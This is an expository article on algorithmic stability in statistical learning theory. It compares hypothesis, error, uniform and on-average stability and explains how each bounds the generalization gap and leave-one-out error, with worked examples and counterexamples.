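# Algorithmic stability: hypothesis, error, uniform and on-average stability compared

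## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be stable?

A learning algorithm is stable if changing one example in its training data changes its result only a little. Algorithmic stability belongs to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a model fitted to a finite set of examples will perform on new ones. It is used there mainly to bound the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. "Only a little" can mean several things, and most of the theory uses four definitions: hypothesis stability, error stability, uniform stability and on-average stability.

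Averaging is a simple example of a stable algorithm. Suppose the training data are n numbers between 0 and 1, and the algorithm returns their average. Replacing one of them with another number between 0 and 1 changes the average by at most 1/n. If we score the algorithm by the distance between its answer and a test number, the score also changes by at most 1/n, whatever the test number is.

### The setting

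A sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n training examples drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. (Many papers write m for n.) In classification, an example is a pair, such as an image and its correct label. A learning algorithm A takes a sample S and returns a model A(S). In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) assume that A is deterministic and that the order of the examples does not affect its output.

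A loss function ℓ gives every model a score on every example, from 0 up to a loss bound M. For classification the usual loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so M = 1. Three quantities follow from it:

- The risk, or test error, R(S), is the expected loss of A(S) on a fresh example z.
- The empirical risk, or training error, is the average loss on the model's own training examples: R̂(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S), zᵢ).
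- The leave-one-out error is (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ), where S⁻ⁱ is the sample without its i-th example.

The generalization gap is the risk minus the training error, R(S) − R̂(S). In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) highlight that risk equals training error plus gap, which they admit is a tautology. The identity is useful because it separates the training error, which can be computed and which training usually reduces, from the gap, which theorists have to bound because the distribution is unknown. A small gap does not guarantee low risk. For example, an algorithm that returns the same model whatever the data is perfectly stable, and its gap shrinks as n grows, but its risk may be very high.

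The leave-one-out error is an older alternative to the training error as an estimate of risk. To compute it, one trains n times, each time leaving out one example and testing the resulting model on it. No model is tested on an example it was trained on, so the expected leave-one-out error equals the expected risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, warn against treating the n tests as independent trials, since any two of the n models share n − 2 training examples. If deleting one example can make the algorithm produce a model with much larger error, there is little reason to expect the leave-one-out error to be close to the risk of A(S), the model trained on all n examples, so some form of stability is needed.

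### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

Suppose someone fixes a model w before seeing any data. Its losses on z₁, …, zₙ are then independent random numbers whose mean is the risk of w, so their average approaches that risk as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded independent quantities, implies that the gap of w is at most M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.012.

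The argument fails for a learned model because, as Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Stability I*, the algorithm selects the model using the same observations that are then used to evaluate it. Each term ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) depends on the whole sample through A(S), so the terms are no longer independent. Their mean also generally differs from the risk, because the choice of model depends on zᵢ. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the gap between training error and risk has mean zero for a fixed model but generally not for a learned one. The training error can therefore be biased as well as noisy, and a bound on the noise does not limit the bias.

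The training error can be far below the risk, however large the sample. Take the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input, and let the labels be fair coin flips independent of the inputs. If no two inputs coincide, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is 0. The risk is 1/2 because no rule can predict a fair coin flip better than chance. The gap is therefore 1/2 at every sample size. The leave-one-out error is more accurate here, since its expected value is 1/2, the same as the risk.

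### Two ways to control the gap

The best-known remedy is to bound the gap for every model the algorithm might have returned. If no model in the class has a large gap, the chosen one doesn't, however the algorithm chose it. Theorists call this uniform convergence, and the bound is looser for richer classes. For example, suppose 1,024 models each guess ten binary labels at random. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63 per cent. For infinite classes of binary classifiers, the usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Kearns and Ron quote a bound due to Vapnik, which states that for a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's training error lies within 2√((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ))/n)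 of its risk. With d = 10 and the same n and δ as before, the bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.012 for a single fixed model.

Stability measures how much the model an algorithm returns depends on any one example, regardless of which other models it could have returned. Bousquet and Elisseeff contrast this focus on how the algorithm searches with VC theory, which considers only the size of the space it searches. Nearest-neighbour rules are the standard case where this matters. Their VC dimension is infinite, so the VC bound gives no guarantee, yet each prediction depends on only a few nearby examples and most deletions leave it unchanged. Stability is therefore a property of the learning rule rather than the class of models, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) stress in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, so two algorithms that search the same class can differ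 completely in stability.

### Four choices behind every definition

Stability has many definitions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that they are not always comparable. All of them measure how much a learning algorithm's output changes when the training sample changes slightly. They differ in what counts as a small change, which feature of the output is measured, where it is measured, and how the results are combined into one number.

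The small change is nearly always the removal of one example or its replacement by another. Removal matches the leave-one-out error, while replacement keeps the sample size at n, which simplifies many proofs. The new example may be a fresh random draw or, under a stricter definition, any example. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample with zᵢ replaced, β a stability constant under removal and γ one under replacement. Removing the i-th example from either S or S⁽ⁱ⁾ leaves the same sample, S⁻ⁱ. Under uniform stability, the losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) therefore each differ from that of A(S⁻ⁱ) by at most β, so they differ from each other by at most 2β, and γ ≤ 2β. A small γ does not guarantee a small β. If an algorithm returns one fixed model for even n and another for odd n, replacing an example has no effect, but removing one switches the model, so γ = 0 while β can be large.

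A definition of stability must also specify what to compare, usually the loss at a particular point. Comparing the two models' risks instead is less strict, because a new model can do worse on some inputs and better on others and still have the same risk. Comparing the models themselves, through a distance between their functions or parameters, is usually stricter, since models with quite different parameters can make nearly the same predictions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability and Generalization of Triplet Learning*, sort seven published definitions partly by this choice. Five compare losses or averages of losses, and two compare models.

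A definition that compares losses must specify the point at which they are measured, which could be a fresh example, the example that was changed, or any point at all. The choice matters, as the earlier example of the nearest-neighbour rule with coin-flip labels shows when one training example is removed. The loss on a fresh example can change only if the removed example was its nearest neighbour, which has probability 1/n, and even then the new neighbour's label differs only half the time. The expected absolute change in loss is therefore 1/(2n). At the removed example itself, the loss was 0 before the removal and is 1 half the time afterwards, so the expected change is 1/2 for every n.

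The last choice is how to aggregate the changes. Increases and decreases cancel in a signed mean but not in a mean absolute value. A high-probability version, which Kearns and Ron prefer, allows large changes if they are rare, while a worst-case version allows no exceptions and does not depend on the distribution. A definition can also combine these approaches, as one in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does by averaging over the n positions in the sample but taking the worst case over everything else.

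The four main definitions combine these choices as follows.

| Definition | Change to the sample | Quantity compared | Test point | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | Remove one example | Loss | A fresh example | Mean absolute value |
| Error stability | Remove one example | Risk | None in particular, as risk already averages over fresh examples | Worst case over samples, or high probability |
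| Uniform stability | Remove or replace one example | Loss | Any point | Worst case over samples, changes and points |
| On-average stability | Replace one example | Loss | The example that enters the sample | Signed mean |

Hypothesis stability also has a pointwise form, in which the test point is the removed example instead of a fresh one. On-average stability has other names, including "average stability" in Hardt and Recht.

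The four definitions give different constants for the nearest-neighbour rule on coin flips, so calling the rule "stable" is uninformative without naming the definition. The error-stability constant is 0, because every model has risk 1/2. The hypothesis-stability constant is 1/(2n). The on-average-stability constant is 1/2, equal to the generalization gap, and the uniform-stability constant is 1, the largest possible value.

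A smaller constant means a more stable algorithm, which is why Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules*, think "sensitivity" would have been a better word. Every algorithm has some constant, since no loss can change by more than M, so the important property is how fast the constant falls as n grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm "stable" only if its constant falls like 1/n. Papers also use the same name for different definitions. Bousquet and Elisseeff's error stability must hold for every sample, whereas Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári average over samples before comparing the two risks. Chen and colleagues define hypothesis stability by replacing a training example, while the other two papers remove one.

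### A short history

Research on stability began with the leave-one-out error. In *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, Rogers and Wagner (1978) showed that, for classifiers that decide from the k nearest examples, the expected squared difference between the leave-one-out error and the risk is at most of order k/n for any distribution. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates*, improved this to bounds whose failure probability falls exponentially in n. A companion paper, *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules* (1979), treated another family of classifiers. These authors used stability without defining it as a concept. Kearns and Ron, in a 1999 paper in *Neural Computation*, named hypothesis stability, judged it too demanding for many algorithms that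 minimize training error, and introduced error stability as a weaker substitute. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability, a stronger condition that support vector machines and many other regularized methods still meet. In 2010 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that some problems are learnable even though uniform convergence fails, and that a suitable form of stability still distinguishes learnable problems from unlearnable ones. The question of how large the gap between training error and risk can be, with high probability, for a uniformly stable algorithm stayed open until 2026, when Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen settled it up to constant factors.

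## Why does on-average stability equal the expected gap?

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's loss on examples it has seen and its loss on examples it hasn't. On-average stability measures this difference one example at a time, by how much the loss on an example changes when that example enters the sample. In expectation the two are equal in size for any algorithm and any distribution, and the proof takes a few lines.

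Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from n training examples z₁, …, zₙ and n spare examples z₁′, …, zₙ′, all drawn independently from the same distribution. As before, S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sample S with zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ. An algorithm A has average replace-one stability with rate s(n) if

|(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′)]| ≤ s(n),

where a rate is a bound that falls to 0 as n grows. Both terms test a model on zᵢ′. The first model had zᵢ′ in its training sample and the second did not. The absolute value stands outside the sum and the expectation, so increases and decreases in loss can cancel.

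The average over i matters for algorithms that treat positions differently, such as one that uses only the first example. If the order of the examples makes no difference, all n terms are equal and one of them is enough. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume this symmetry and state their version (Lemma 7) for a single i.

### The proof by renaming

The expected training error is an average of n terms, E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. Take one of them. Since zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and the test point zᵢ into zᵢ′, so

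E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

Each side is the expected loss on an example that sits at position i of the training sample.

The risk needs no renaming. The spare example zᵢ′ is not in S, so it is a fresh example for the model A(S), and E[R(S)] = E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′)] for every i. Averaging over i and subtracting the training error gives

E[R(S) − R̂(S)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

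The right-hand side is the expression in the definition with its sign reversed. An algorithm therefore has average replace-one stability with rate s(n) exactly when the absolute value of its expected gap is at most s(n) (Lemma 11 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues).

The equality is easy to check for an algorithm that returns the average of its examples. Suppose the examples are n numbers with variance σ², and the loss is the squared distance from the average to the test number. If the test number is outside the sample, the expected loss is σ² + σ²/n. Including it in the sample pulls the average towards it and lowers the expected loss to σ² − σ²/n. The difference, 2σ²/n, is the on-average stability, and it equals the expected risk minus the expected training error. For 100 fair coin flips, scored 0 or 1, it is 0.005.

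One can also evaluate the loss at the example that leaves the sample instead of the one that enters. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives both forms, and swapping the names of the two examples again turns one into the other. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, used the form with the example that leaves and called the quantity "average stability". Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the identity for symmetric algorithms in 2002, before the work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that Hardt and Recht credit for it.

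Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the same method to the leave-one-out error. Its expected difference from the risk of A(S) is the change in expected risk from training on n examples instead of n − 1. In the coin-flip example, this difference has a magnitude of about 0.000025, some 200 times smaller than the bias of the training error. Despite its smaller bias, the leave-one-out error is not always the better estimate, because its variance is generally large, as Rakhlin and colleagues point out.

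### What the identity leaves open

The identity is exact and holds for any algorithm, so any bound on how much the loss on an example changes when it replaces another in the training set also bounds the expected gap. For instance, if an algorithm is uniformly stable, so that replacing one training example changes the loss at any point by at most γ, then the expected gap is at most γ.

For the same reason, the identity alone doesn't explain why an algorithm's expected gap is small. Small on-average stability and a small expected gap are the same property. The identity helps only when on-average stability is easier to bound than the expected gap. It often is, because on-average stability compares two runs of one algorithm on samples that share n − 1 examples, and for some algorithms one can bound the difference between the runs without knowing the distribution.

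A second limitation is that the identity concerns only the mean of the gap. Zhao notes that it provides no high-probability statement about the sample at hand. It also does not bound the gap's typical size, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average.

Positive and negative gaps can cancel completely. Rakhlin and colleagues describe a learner that memorizes its training data. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], every correct label is 1, and the learner predicts 1 on the inputs it has seen and 0 on all others. Its training error is 0 and its risk is 1, so its gap is 1. A contrary learner that predicts 0 on the inputs it has seen and 1 on all others has training error 1 and risk 0, so its gap is −1. Suppose an algorithm acts as the memorizer when the average of its training inputs is below 1/2, and as the contrary learner otherwise. Each case has probability 1/2, so the expected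 gap is 0 and the on-average stability is perfect, even though the training error differs from the risk by 1, the largest possible difference, on every sample.

### Why cancellation fails for algorithms that fit their data

The contrary learner gets every training example wrong even though a model that gets them all right is available. An algorithm that tries to fit its data cannot do this, so it cannot produce the large negative gaps needed for cancellation.

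Let R(h) and R̂(h) be the risk and training error of any model h in a class, and let ĥ be a model with the lowest training error in that class. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means returning such a model. An algorithm is a near-ERM rule with rate t(n) if its expected excess training error, E[R̂(A(S)) − R̂(ĥ)], is at most t(n). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this an "asymptotic empirical risk minimizer", or AERM, and say that an algorithm generalizes with rate g(n) if E|R(S) − R̂(S)| ≤ g(n). The absolute value is inside the expectation, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel.

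Their Lemma 14 states that if a near-ERM rule has an expected gap of at most s(n) in absolute value, then it generalizes with rate

g(n) = s(n) + 2t(n) + 2M/√n.

(They let losses range from −M to M. Their bounds also hold for losses between 0 and M, where some of the constants could be smaller.)

The proof compares the learned model with h*, the model in the class with the lowest risk, or one very close to it if no best model exists. The choice of h* does not depend on the sample. The amount by which training error exceeds risk splits into four parts:

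R̂(A(S)) − R(A(S)) = [R̂(A(S)) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)] + [R(h*) − R(A(S))].

The second bracket is at most 0 because no model has a lower training error than ĥ, and the fourth is at most 0 because no model has a lower risk than h*. Training error therefore exceeds risk by at most Y, the sum of the first and third brackets. The first has expected value at most t(n), by the definition of a near-ERM rule. The third involves a single fixed model, so the law of large numbers applies and its mean absolute value is at most M/√n. Therefore, E|Y| ≤ t(n) + M/√n.

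The last step is to turn this one-sided bound into a two-sided one. *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009), a forerunner of the 2010 paper, gives the clearer argument. Let X be the training error minus the risk, and X₊ its positive part, which equals X when X is positive and 0 otherwise. Then |X| = 2X₊ − X, and X₊ is never more than |Y|. Taking expectations gives E|X| ≤ 2E|Y| + |E X|, which is the lemma. If a variable has a mean near 0 and rarely goes far above 0, it also rarely goes far below 0.

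For exact ERM with M = 1 and n = 10,000, the typical gap therefore exceeds the absolute expected gap by at most 0.02. A term of order 1/√n is unavoidable. If the class contains only one model, the algorithm always returns that model and its on-average stability is 0, but the model's training error still fluctuates around its risk by order 1/√n.

Rakhlin and colleagues had already shown for exact ERM that a vanishing expected gap is equivalent to a vanishing typical gap. They describe the gap as "almost positive" and show that the probability that training error exceeds risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²/M²), or about 1 in 3,000 for n = 10,000, M = 1 and ε = 0.02. No such bound limits how far training error can fall below risk, which is the usual danger, so on-average stability has to control that side of the gap.

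### From a small gap to learning

Learning requires more than a small gap, since an algorithm that ignores its data also has one. Let R* be the lowest risk that models in the class can reach or approach. An algorithm is consistent with rate c(n) under a distribution if its expected risk is at most R* + c(n), and universally consistent if a single rate works for all distributions. A learning problem consists of a class of models and a loss, and it is learnable if some algorithm is universally consistent for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply these definitions in Vapnik's General Learning Setting, which covers classification, regression, k-means clustering, density estimation and convex optimization from random data.

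Stability and a good fit are together sufficient. By their Theorem 8, a near-ERM rule with average replace-one stability s(n) is consistent and generalizes under the same distribution, with rates

c(n) ≤ s(n) + t(n) and g(n) ≤ s(n) + 2t(n) + 2M/√n.

The bound on g(n) follows from Lemma 14 and the renaming identity. For c(n), the fixed model h* has expected training error R(h*), which is equal to R* or arbitrarily close to it. The algorithm's expected training error exceeds that of h* by at most t(n), and its expected risk exceeds its expected training error by at most s(n). Adding these two inequalities gives the bound on c(n).

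It is harder to say whether learning also requires stability. Mukherjee, Niyogi, Poggio and colleagues (2006), in *Learning theory*, proved that a remove-one form of stability is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent when losses are bounded. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, the proof of necessity relies on uniform convergence. It assumes that a consistent ERM implies small gaps across the entire class, then derives stability from those gaps. This assumption provably holds in supervised classification and regression but can fail elsewhere, so the 2006 result showed stability to be necessary only where uniform convergence was already necessary. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) accordingly restricts the claim that stability of ERM characterizes learnability to certain classes of loss functions.

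Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which both uniform convergence and ERM fail. The task is to find the centre of a cloud of points in a space with infinitely many coordinates, from examples that each reveal only some coordinates of one point. The loss is the distance between the guess and the point over the revealed coordinates. Suppose every point is at the origin and each example reveals each coordinate with probability 1/2. For any number of examples n, some coordinate almost surely stays hidden in all of them. A guess one unit from the origin along that coordinate has training error 0 but risk 1/2, while the origin has risk 0. Adding a small term to the loss makes the minimizer of training error unique, and its risk is then always at least 1/2, although the best possible risk is at most 0.01. An algorithm that adds a penalty for distance from the origin can still learn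 the problem.

So a learnable problem need not have a stable ERM, or even a consistent one. Every learnable problem might still have some stable near-ERM rule.

### Why a consistent near-ERM rule must be stable

For near-ERM rules the converse does hold, provided that consistency is universal. Theorem 9 states that universal average replace-one stability, universal consistency and universal generalization are equivalent for such rules. If a near-ERM rule is universally consistent with rate c(n), its stability rate is at most

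s(n) ≤ t(n) + 3c(n^(1/4)) + 4M/√n.

The proof relies on a lemma about learnable problems rather than on uniform convergence. By this lemma, the lowest training error in the class approaches R*, even when the model that attains it has high risk. In the hidden-coordinates example, ERM picks a model with high risk, but its training error of 0 is a correct estimate of the best possible risk.

The lemma can be proved by training any universally consistent algorithm on k examples drawn at random with replacement from S. If k is much smaller than √n, repeats are unlikely. Without repeats, the k examples are an ordinary sample from the unknown distribution, so the resulting model has risk close to R*. The k examples are also a sample from the uniform distribution over the n examples in S, and risk under that distribution is the training error on S. Since the algorithm is consistent under every distribution,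 the model's training error on S is close to the minimum. The model saw only k of the n examples, so its training error on S must also be close to its risk. The minimum training error is therefore close to R*. The total discrepancy is at most 2c(k) + 2M/√n + 2Mk²/n, and choosing k = n^(1/4) makes the last two terms add up to 4M/√n.

A near-ERM rule has a training error close to the minimum, which is close to R*. If the rule is also consistent, its risk is close to R* too. Its training error and risk are therefore close to each other, so the renaming identity implies that the rule is stable, which proves the theorem.

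These rates are too slow to be useful in practice. Suppose c(n) = 1/√n and losses lie between 0 and 1, so no stability constant can exceed 1. At n = 10,000, the term 3c(n^(1/4)) alone is about 0.95, and bringing it below 0.1 takes roughly 656 billion examples. The theorem gives information about which algorithms can exist, but little about how stable a given one is at a realistic sample size.

ERM can be consistent under one distribution without being stable. Let the examples be numbers in [0, 1] and the models be finite sets of numbers, with loss 1 if the test number is outside the set and 0 if it is inside. Under any continuous distribution, a finite set has probability 0 of containing a fresh number, so every model has risk 1 and every algorithm is trivially consistent. ERM returns a set that contains the whole sample, so its training error is 0. Its gap is therefore 1, and it is not stable.

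The same example also proves that the problem is not learnable. On a learnable problem, under any distribution, an algorithm that has two of the three properties (near-ERM, consistent, generalizing) must have the third. Here ERM is consistent under a continuous distribution but does not generalize, so the problem has no universally consistent algorithm.

### Every learnable problem has a stable learner

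The main result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, Theorem 7, covers all learnable problems and uses a stronger definition. An algorithm has uniform replace-one stability with rate s(n) if, for every sample, every choice of replacement examples and every test point z,

(1/n) Σᵢ |ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ s(n).

Changes in loss can no longer cancel, and the only remaining average is over positions in the training sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability also takes the worst case over positions. Uniform replace-one stability implies on-average replace-one stability at the same rate.

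Theorem 7 states that a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm for it has uniform replace-one stability and is a near-ERM rule under every distribution. If any algorithm is universally consistent with rate c(n), then there is one with

s(n) = 2M/√n and t(n) = 3c(n^(1/4)) + 8M/√n.

In the other direction, a stable near-ERM rule is universally consistent with rate s(n) + t(n), as Theorem 8 already implies.

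The stable algorithm runs the consistent algorithm, however unstable that is, on only the first √n examples (rounded down). With 10,000 examples, it trains on 100. Replacing any of the unused examples has no effect, so at most √n of the n terms in the sum can differ from 0. None can exceed 2M even if losses range from −M to M, so their average is at most 2M/√n.

The ignored examples act as a test set. They make up 99 per cent of the training error at this sample size, and the model was not trained on them, so the training error on the full sample is close to the risk. In general, the new algorithm generalizes with rate 3M/√n, whether or not the original generalized. It is still consistent, with the slower rate c(√n). Because it is consistent and generalizes on a learnable problem, it must also be a near-ERM rule, even though it ignores most of its data. Its training error is close to its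 risk, its risk is close to R*, and R* is close to the lowest training error in the class.

Meeting the definition this way arguably makes the algorithm no less erratic. The model may still change completely when one of the 100 examples the algorithm uses changes, and only the averaging over positions hides this. The new algorithm need not be uniformly stable in Bousquet and Elisseeff's sense. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a deterministic near-ERM rule cannot always meet that stricter condition, even on a learnable problem.

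The objection no longer applies if the algorithm picks its √n examples at random and we measure its expected loss over that choice. Each example is then used with probability about 1/√n, so replacing any one changes the expected loss at any point by at most about 2M/√n. By allowing randomized algorithms, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem, in which stability holds at every position and the training error is near its minimum on every sample.

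This version leads to a universal learning method. For a given n, the method considers all randomized algorithms that ignore the order of the examples and chooses the one that minimizes the sum of its worst excess training error on any sample and the largest change in its loss when one example changes. ERM alone minimizes the first term, and an algorithm that ignores its data minimizes the second. The method learns every learnable problem, with rate 4c(√n) + 8M/√n. It can't be run in practice because it searches every function from samples to distributions over models, but it works like regularization applied to algorithms instead of models.

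### A consistent algorithm that is not stable

By Theorem 7, every learnable problem has at least one stable learner. A successful learner can still be unstable, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct an example.

The examples are again numbers in [0, 1] and the models finite sets, but the loss is now 1 if the test number is in the set and 0 otherwise. The best model is the empty set, whose loss is always 0. The algorithm returns the empty set if any number occurs twice in the sample, and otherwise returns the sample itself.

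Under a continuous distribution, repeats have probability 0, so the algorithm returns its own sample. Every training number is in the returned set, so the training error is 1. A fresh number almost surely falls outside it, so the risk is 0 and the gap is −1 at every sample size. When a number enters the sample, the loss on it rises from 0 to 1, so the average replace-one stability constant is 1. The algorithm is not a near-ERM rule either, because the empty set has training error 0.

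The algorithm is nevertheless universally consistent. Under a discrete distribution, if the sample contains a repeat, the algorithm returns the empty set and makes no errors. If the n draws contain no repeat, the distribution is very probably spread over so many values that the n in the sample have little total probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is then at most of order log(n/δ)/√n.

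In supervised classification, no such algorithm can exist. If a classification problem is learnable, every universally consistent algorithm for it is a near-ERM rule and generalizes. The renaming identity then implies that the algorithm also has average replace-one stability.

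## What does error stability measure, and why is it not enough?

Error stability measures how much a model's overall risk changes when one training example changes, whereas on-average stability depends on the loss at the example that enters the sample. Kearns and Ron used error stability because they doubted that common algorithms produce nearly the same model when one example is removed.

Their worry was about algorithms that choose between two good but very different models. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs, another is wrong on 20.1 per cent, and no input fools both. They then disagree on 40.1 per cent of inputs. ERM over this pair will settle on the better model eventually, but with 10,000 examples it still picks the worse one over 40 per cent of the time. On a sample where the two are nearly tied, deleting one example can switch the choice. The switch changes two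 predictions in five, but it changes the risk by only 0.001. (If some model in the class makes no errors at all, the problem largely disappears, because with enough data every model that fits the sample must lie close to the correct one.)

### Three definitions with one name

Write R(S⁻ⁱ) for the risk of the model trained without the i-th example. Three versions of error stability are in use:

- Kearns and Ron require that P(|R(S) − R(S⁻ⁱ)| ≥ β₂) ≤ β₁.
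- Bousquet and Elisseeff require that |R(S) − R(S⁻ⁱ)| ≤ β for every sample S and every i.
- Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári require that |E[R(S)] − E[R(S⁻ⁱ)]| ≤ β for every i.

The first version allows large jumps in risk if they are rare, while the second rules them out even on samples that almost never occur. The third measures one step along the algorithm's learning curve, the change in expected risk between n − 1 and n examples. Because it compares averages, upward and downward jumps can cancel.

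A majority rule shows how much the three definitions can differ. Let each label be 1 with probability 0.6, and let the algorithm predict the more common label in its sample for every input, with ties going to 0. Its risk is 0.4 if it predicts 1 and 0.6 if it predicts 0. With n = 101 examples, deletion changes the prediction only when the sample has 51 ones and one of them is deleted, which changes the risk by 0.2. Bousquet and Elisseeff's constant must cover every possible sample, so it is 0.2 however large n is. The change has a probability of about 0.006, so Kearns and Ron's definition holds with β₂ = 0.2 and β₁ of about 0.006. At n = 1,001, with the same β₂, β₁ is about 2 in 100 billion. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's constant at n = 101 is the size of the change times its probability, about 0.0012.

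### The sanity-check bounds

Kearns and Ron used error stability to prove "sanity-check bounds", which are modest guarantees that the leave-one-out error is not much worse than the training error as an estimate of risk. Practitioners used the leave-one-out error because they believed it was usually the better estimate, but for most algorithms nobody had ruled out that it could be arbitrarily bad.

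Their main theorem has three assumptions. The algorithm picks its models from a class of finite VC dimension d, it has error stability (β₁, β₂), and its leave-one-out error is never below its training error. Writing R_loo(S) for the leave-one-out error, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_loo(S) − R(S)| ≤ (1/δ) · [3√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 1)/n) + 3β₁ + β₂].

(If the leave-one-out error can fall below the training error by a small amount, or with a small probability, both numbers join the sum in the brackets.)

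The proof first shows that the leave-one-out error is rarely far below the risk, because uniform convergence keeps the training error from falling far below the risk and the leave-one-out error is at least as large as the training error. It then shows that the leave-one-out error is rarely far above the risk. The expected leave-one-out error equals the expected risk after n − 1 examples, and error stability keeps that close to the risk after n, so the expected value of R_loo(S) − R(S) is at most 3β₁ + β₂. This difference cannot often be far above 0, by the reasoning used for near-ERM rules with the signs reversed. This last step uses only the mean, which is why the bound grows like 1/δ.

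ERM meets all the assumptions when d is finite. If the full-sample model is wrong on an example, the model trained without that example must be wrong on it too. Otherwise the second model would make fewer errors on the full sample than the first, which already makes the fewest possible. Error stability follows from uniform convergence because, with high probability, both models have a risk close to the best in the class, and so close to each other. For ERM, stability is therefore a consequence of the VC bound and adds no independent evidence. Kearns and Ron prove a similar result for randomized algorithms that favour models with fewer training errors without always choosing the best. For gradient descent they give only a plausibility argument, that the parameters are no longer pushed towards fitting an example once it is removed.

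The leave-one-out bound for ERM is 8√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)/δ. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 17.7, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The VC bound on the training error in the same setting was 0.19. The leave-one-out bound drops below 1 only at about 4.9 million examples, so it is useful for how fast it shrinks as n grows.

Better proofs could improve the constants, but in general they could not remove the 1/δ. The majority rule again provides an example, this time with fair coin flips as labels, so that every model has risk 1/2. If the sample contains equally many zeros and ones, deleting any example puts its label in the minority, and the rule predicts it wrongly. The leave-one-out error is therefore 1, while the training error is exactly 1/2, equal to the risk. Such a tie has probability of order 1/√n, about 8 per cent for 100 examples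 and 0.8 per cent for 10,000.

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) calculates how much error these ties cause on average. At n = 10,000, its formula gives a root-mean-square error of 0.045 for the leave-one-out error and 0.005 for the training error, and the ratio grows with n. A sanity-check bound compares worst cases, so it can hold even when the leave-one-out error is a much worse estimate than the training error for a particular algorithm.

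Some dependence on the VC dimension is also unavoidable. For every VC dimension d, Kearns and Ron construct an algorithm that nearly minimizes training error, but its leave-one-out estimate differs from the true error by order d/n with constant probability. Their upper bound on this difference is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

### Does an accurate leave-one-out error require error stability?

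Kearns and Ron's 1997 paper includes a theorem that if an algorithm lacks error stability (β₁, β₂), its leave-one-out error differs from the risk by at least τ with probability at least β₁β₂/2 − τ. The theorem is false. Nachum and colleagues point out that its proof infers a large mean change in risk from frequent large changes in one direction, even though changes in the other direction can cancel them.

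In one counterexample, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct label is 1 for inputs above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Let p be the share of ones in the sample. Given all n examples, the algorithm returns a model whose risk is exactly p. Given fewer, it returns a model that always predicts 0, which has risk 1/2. Each leave-one-out model is therefore wrong exactly when the deleted label is 1, so the leave-one-out error is also p and matches the risk on every sample. But deleting an example still changes the risk from p to 1/2, an average absolute change of 1/4 when n = 2.

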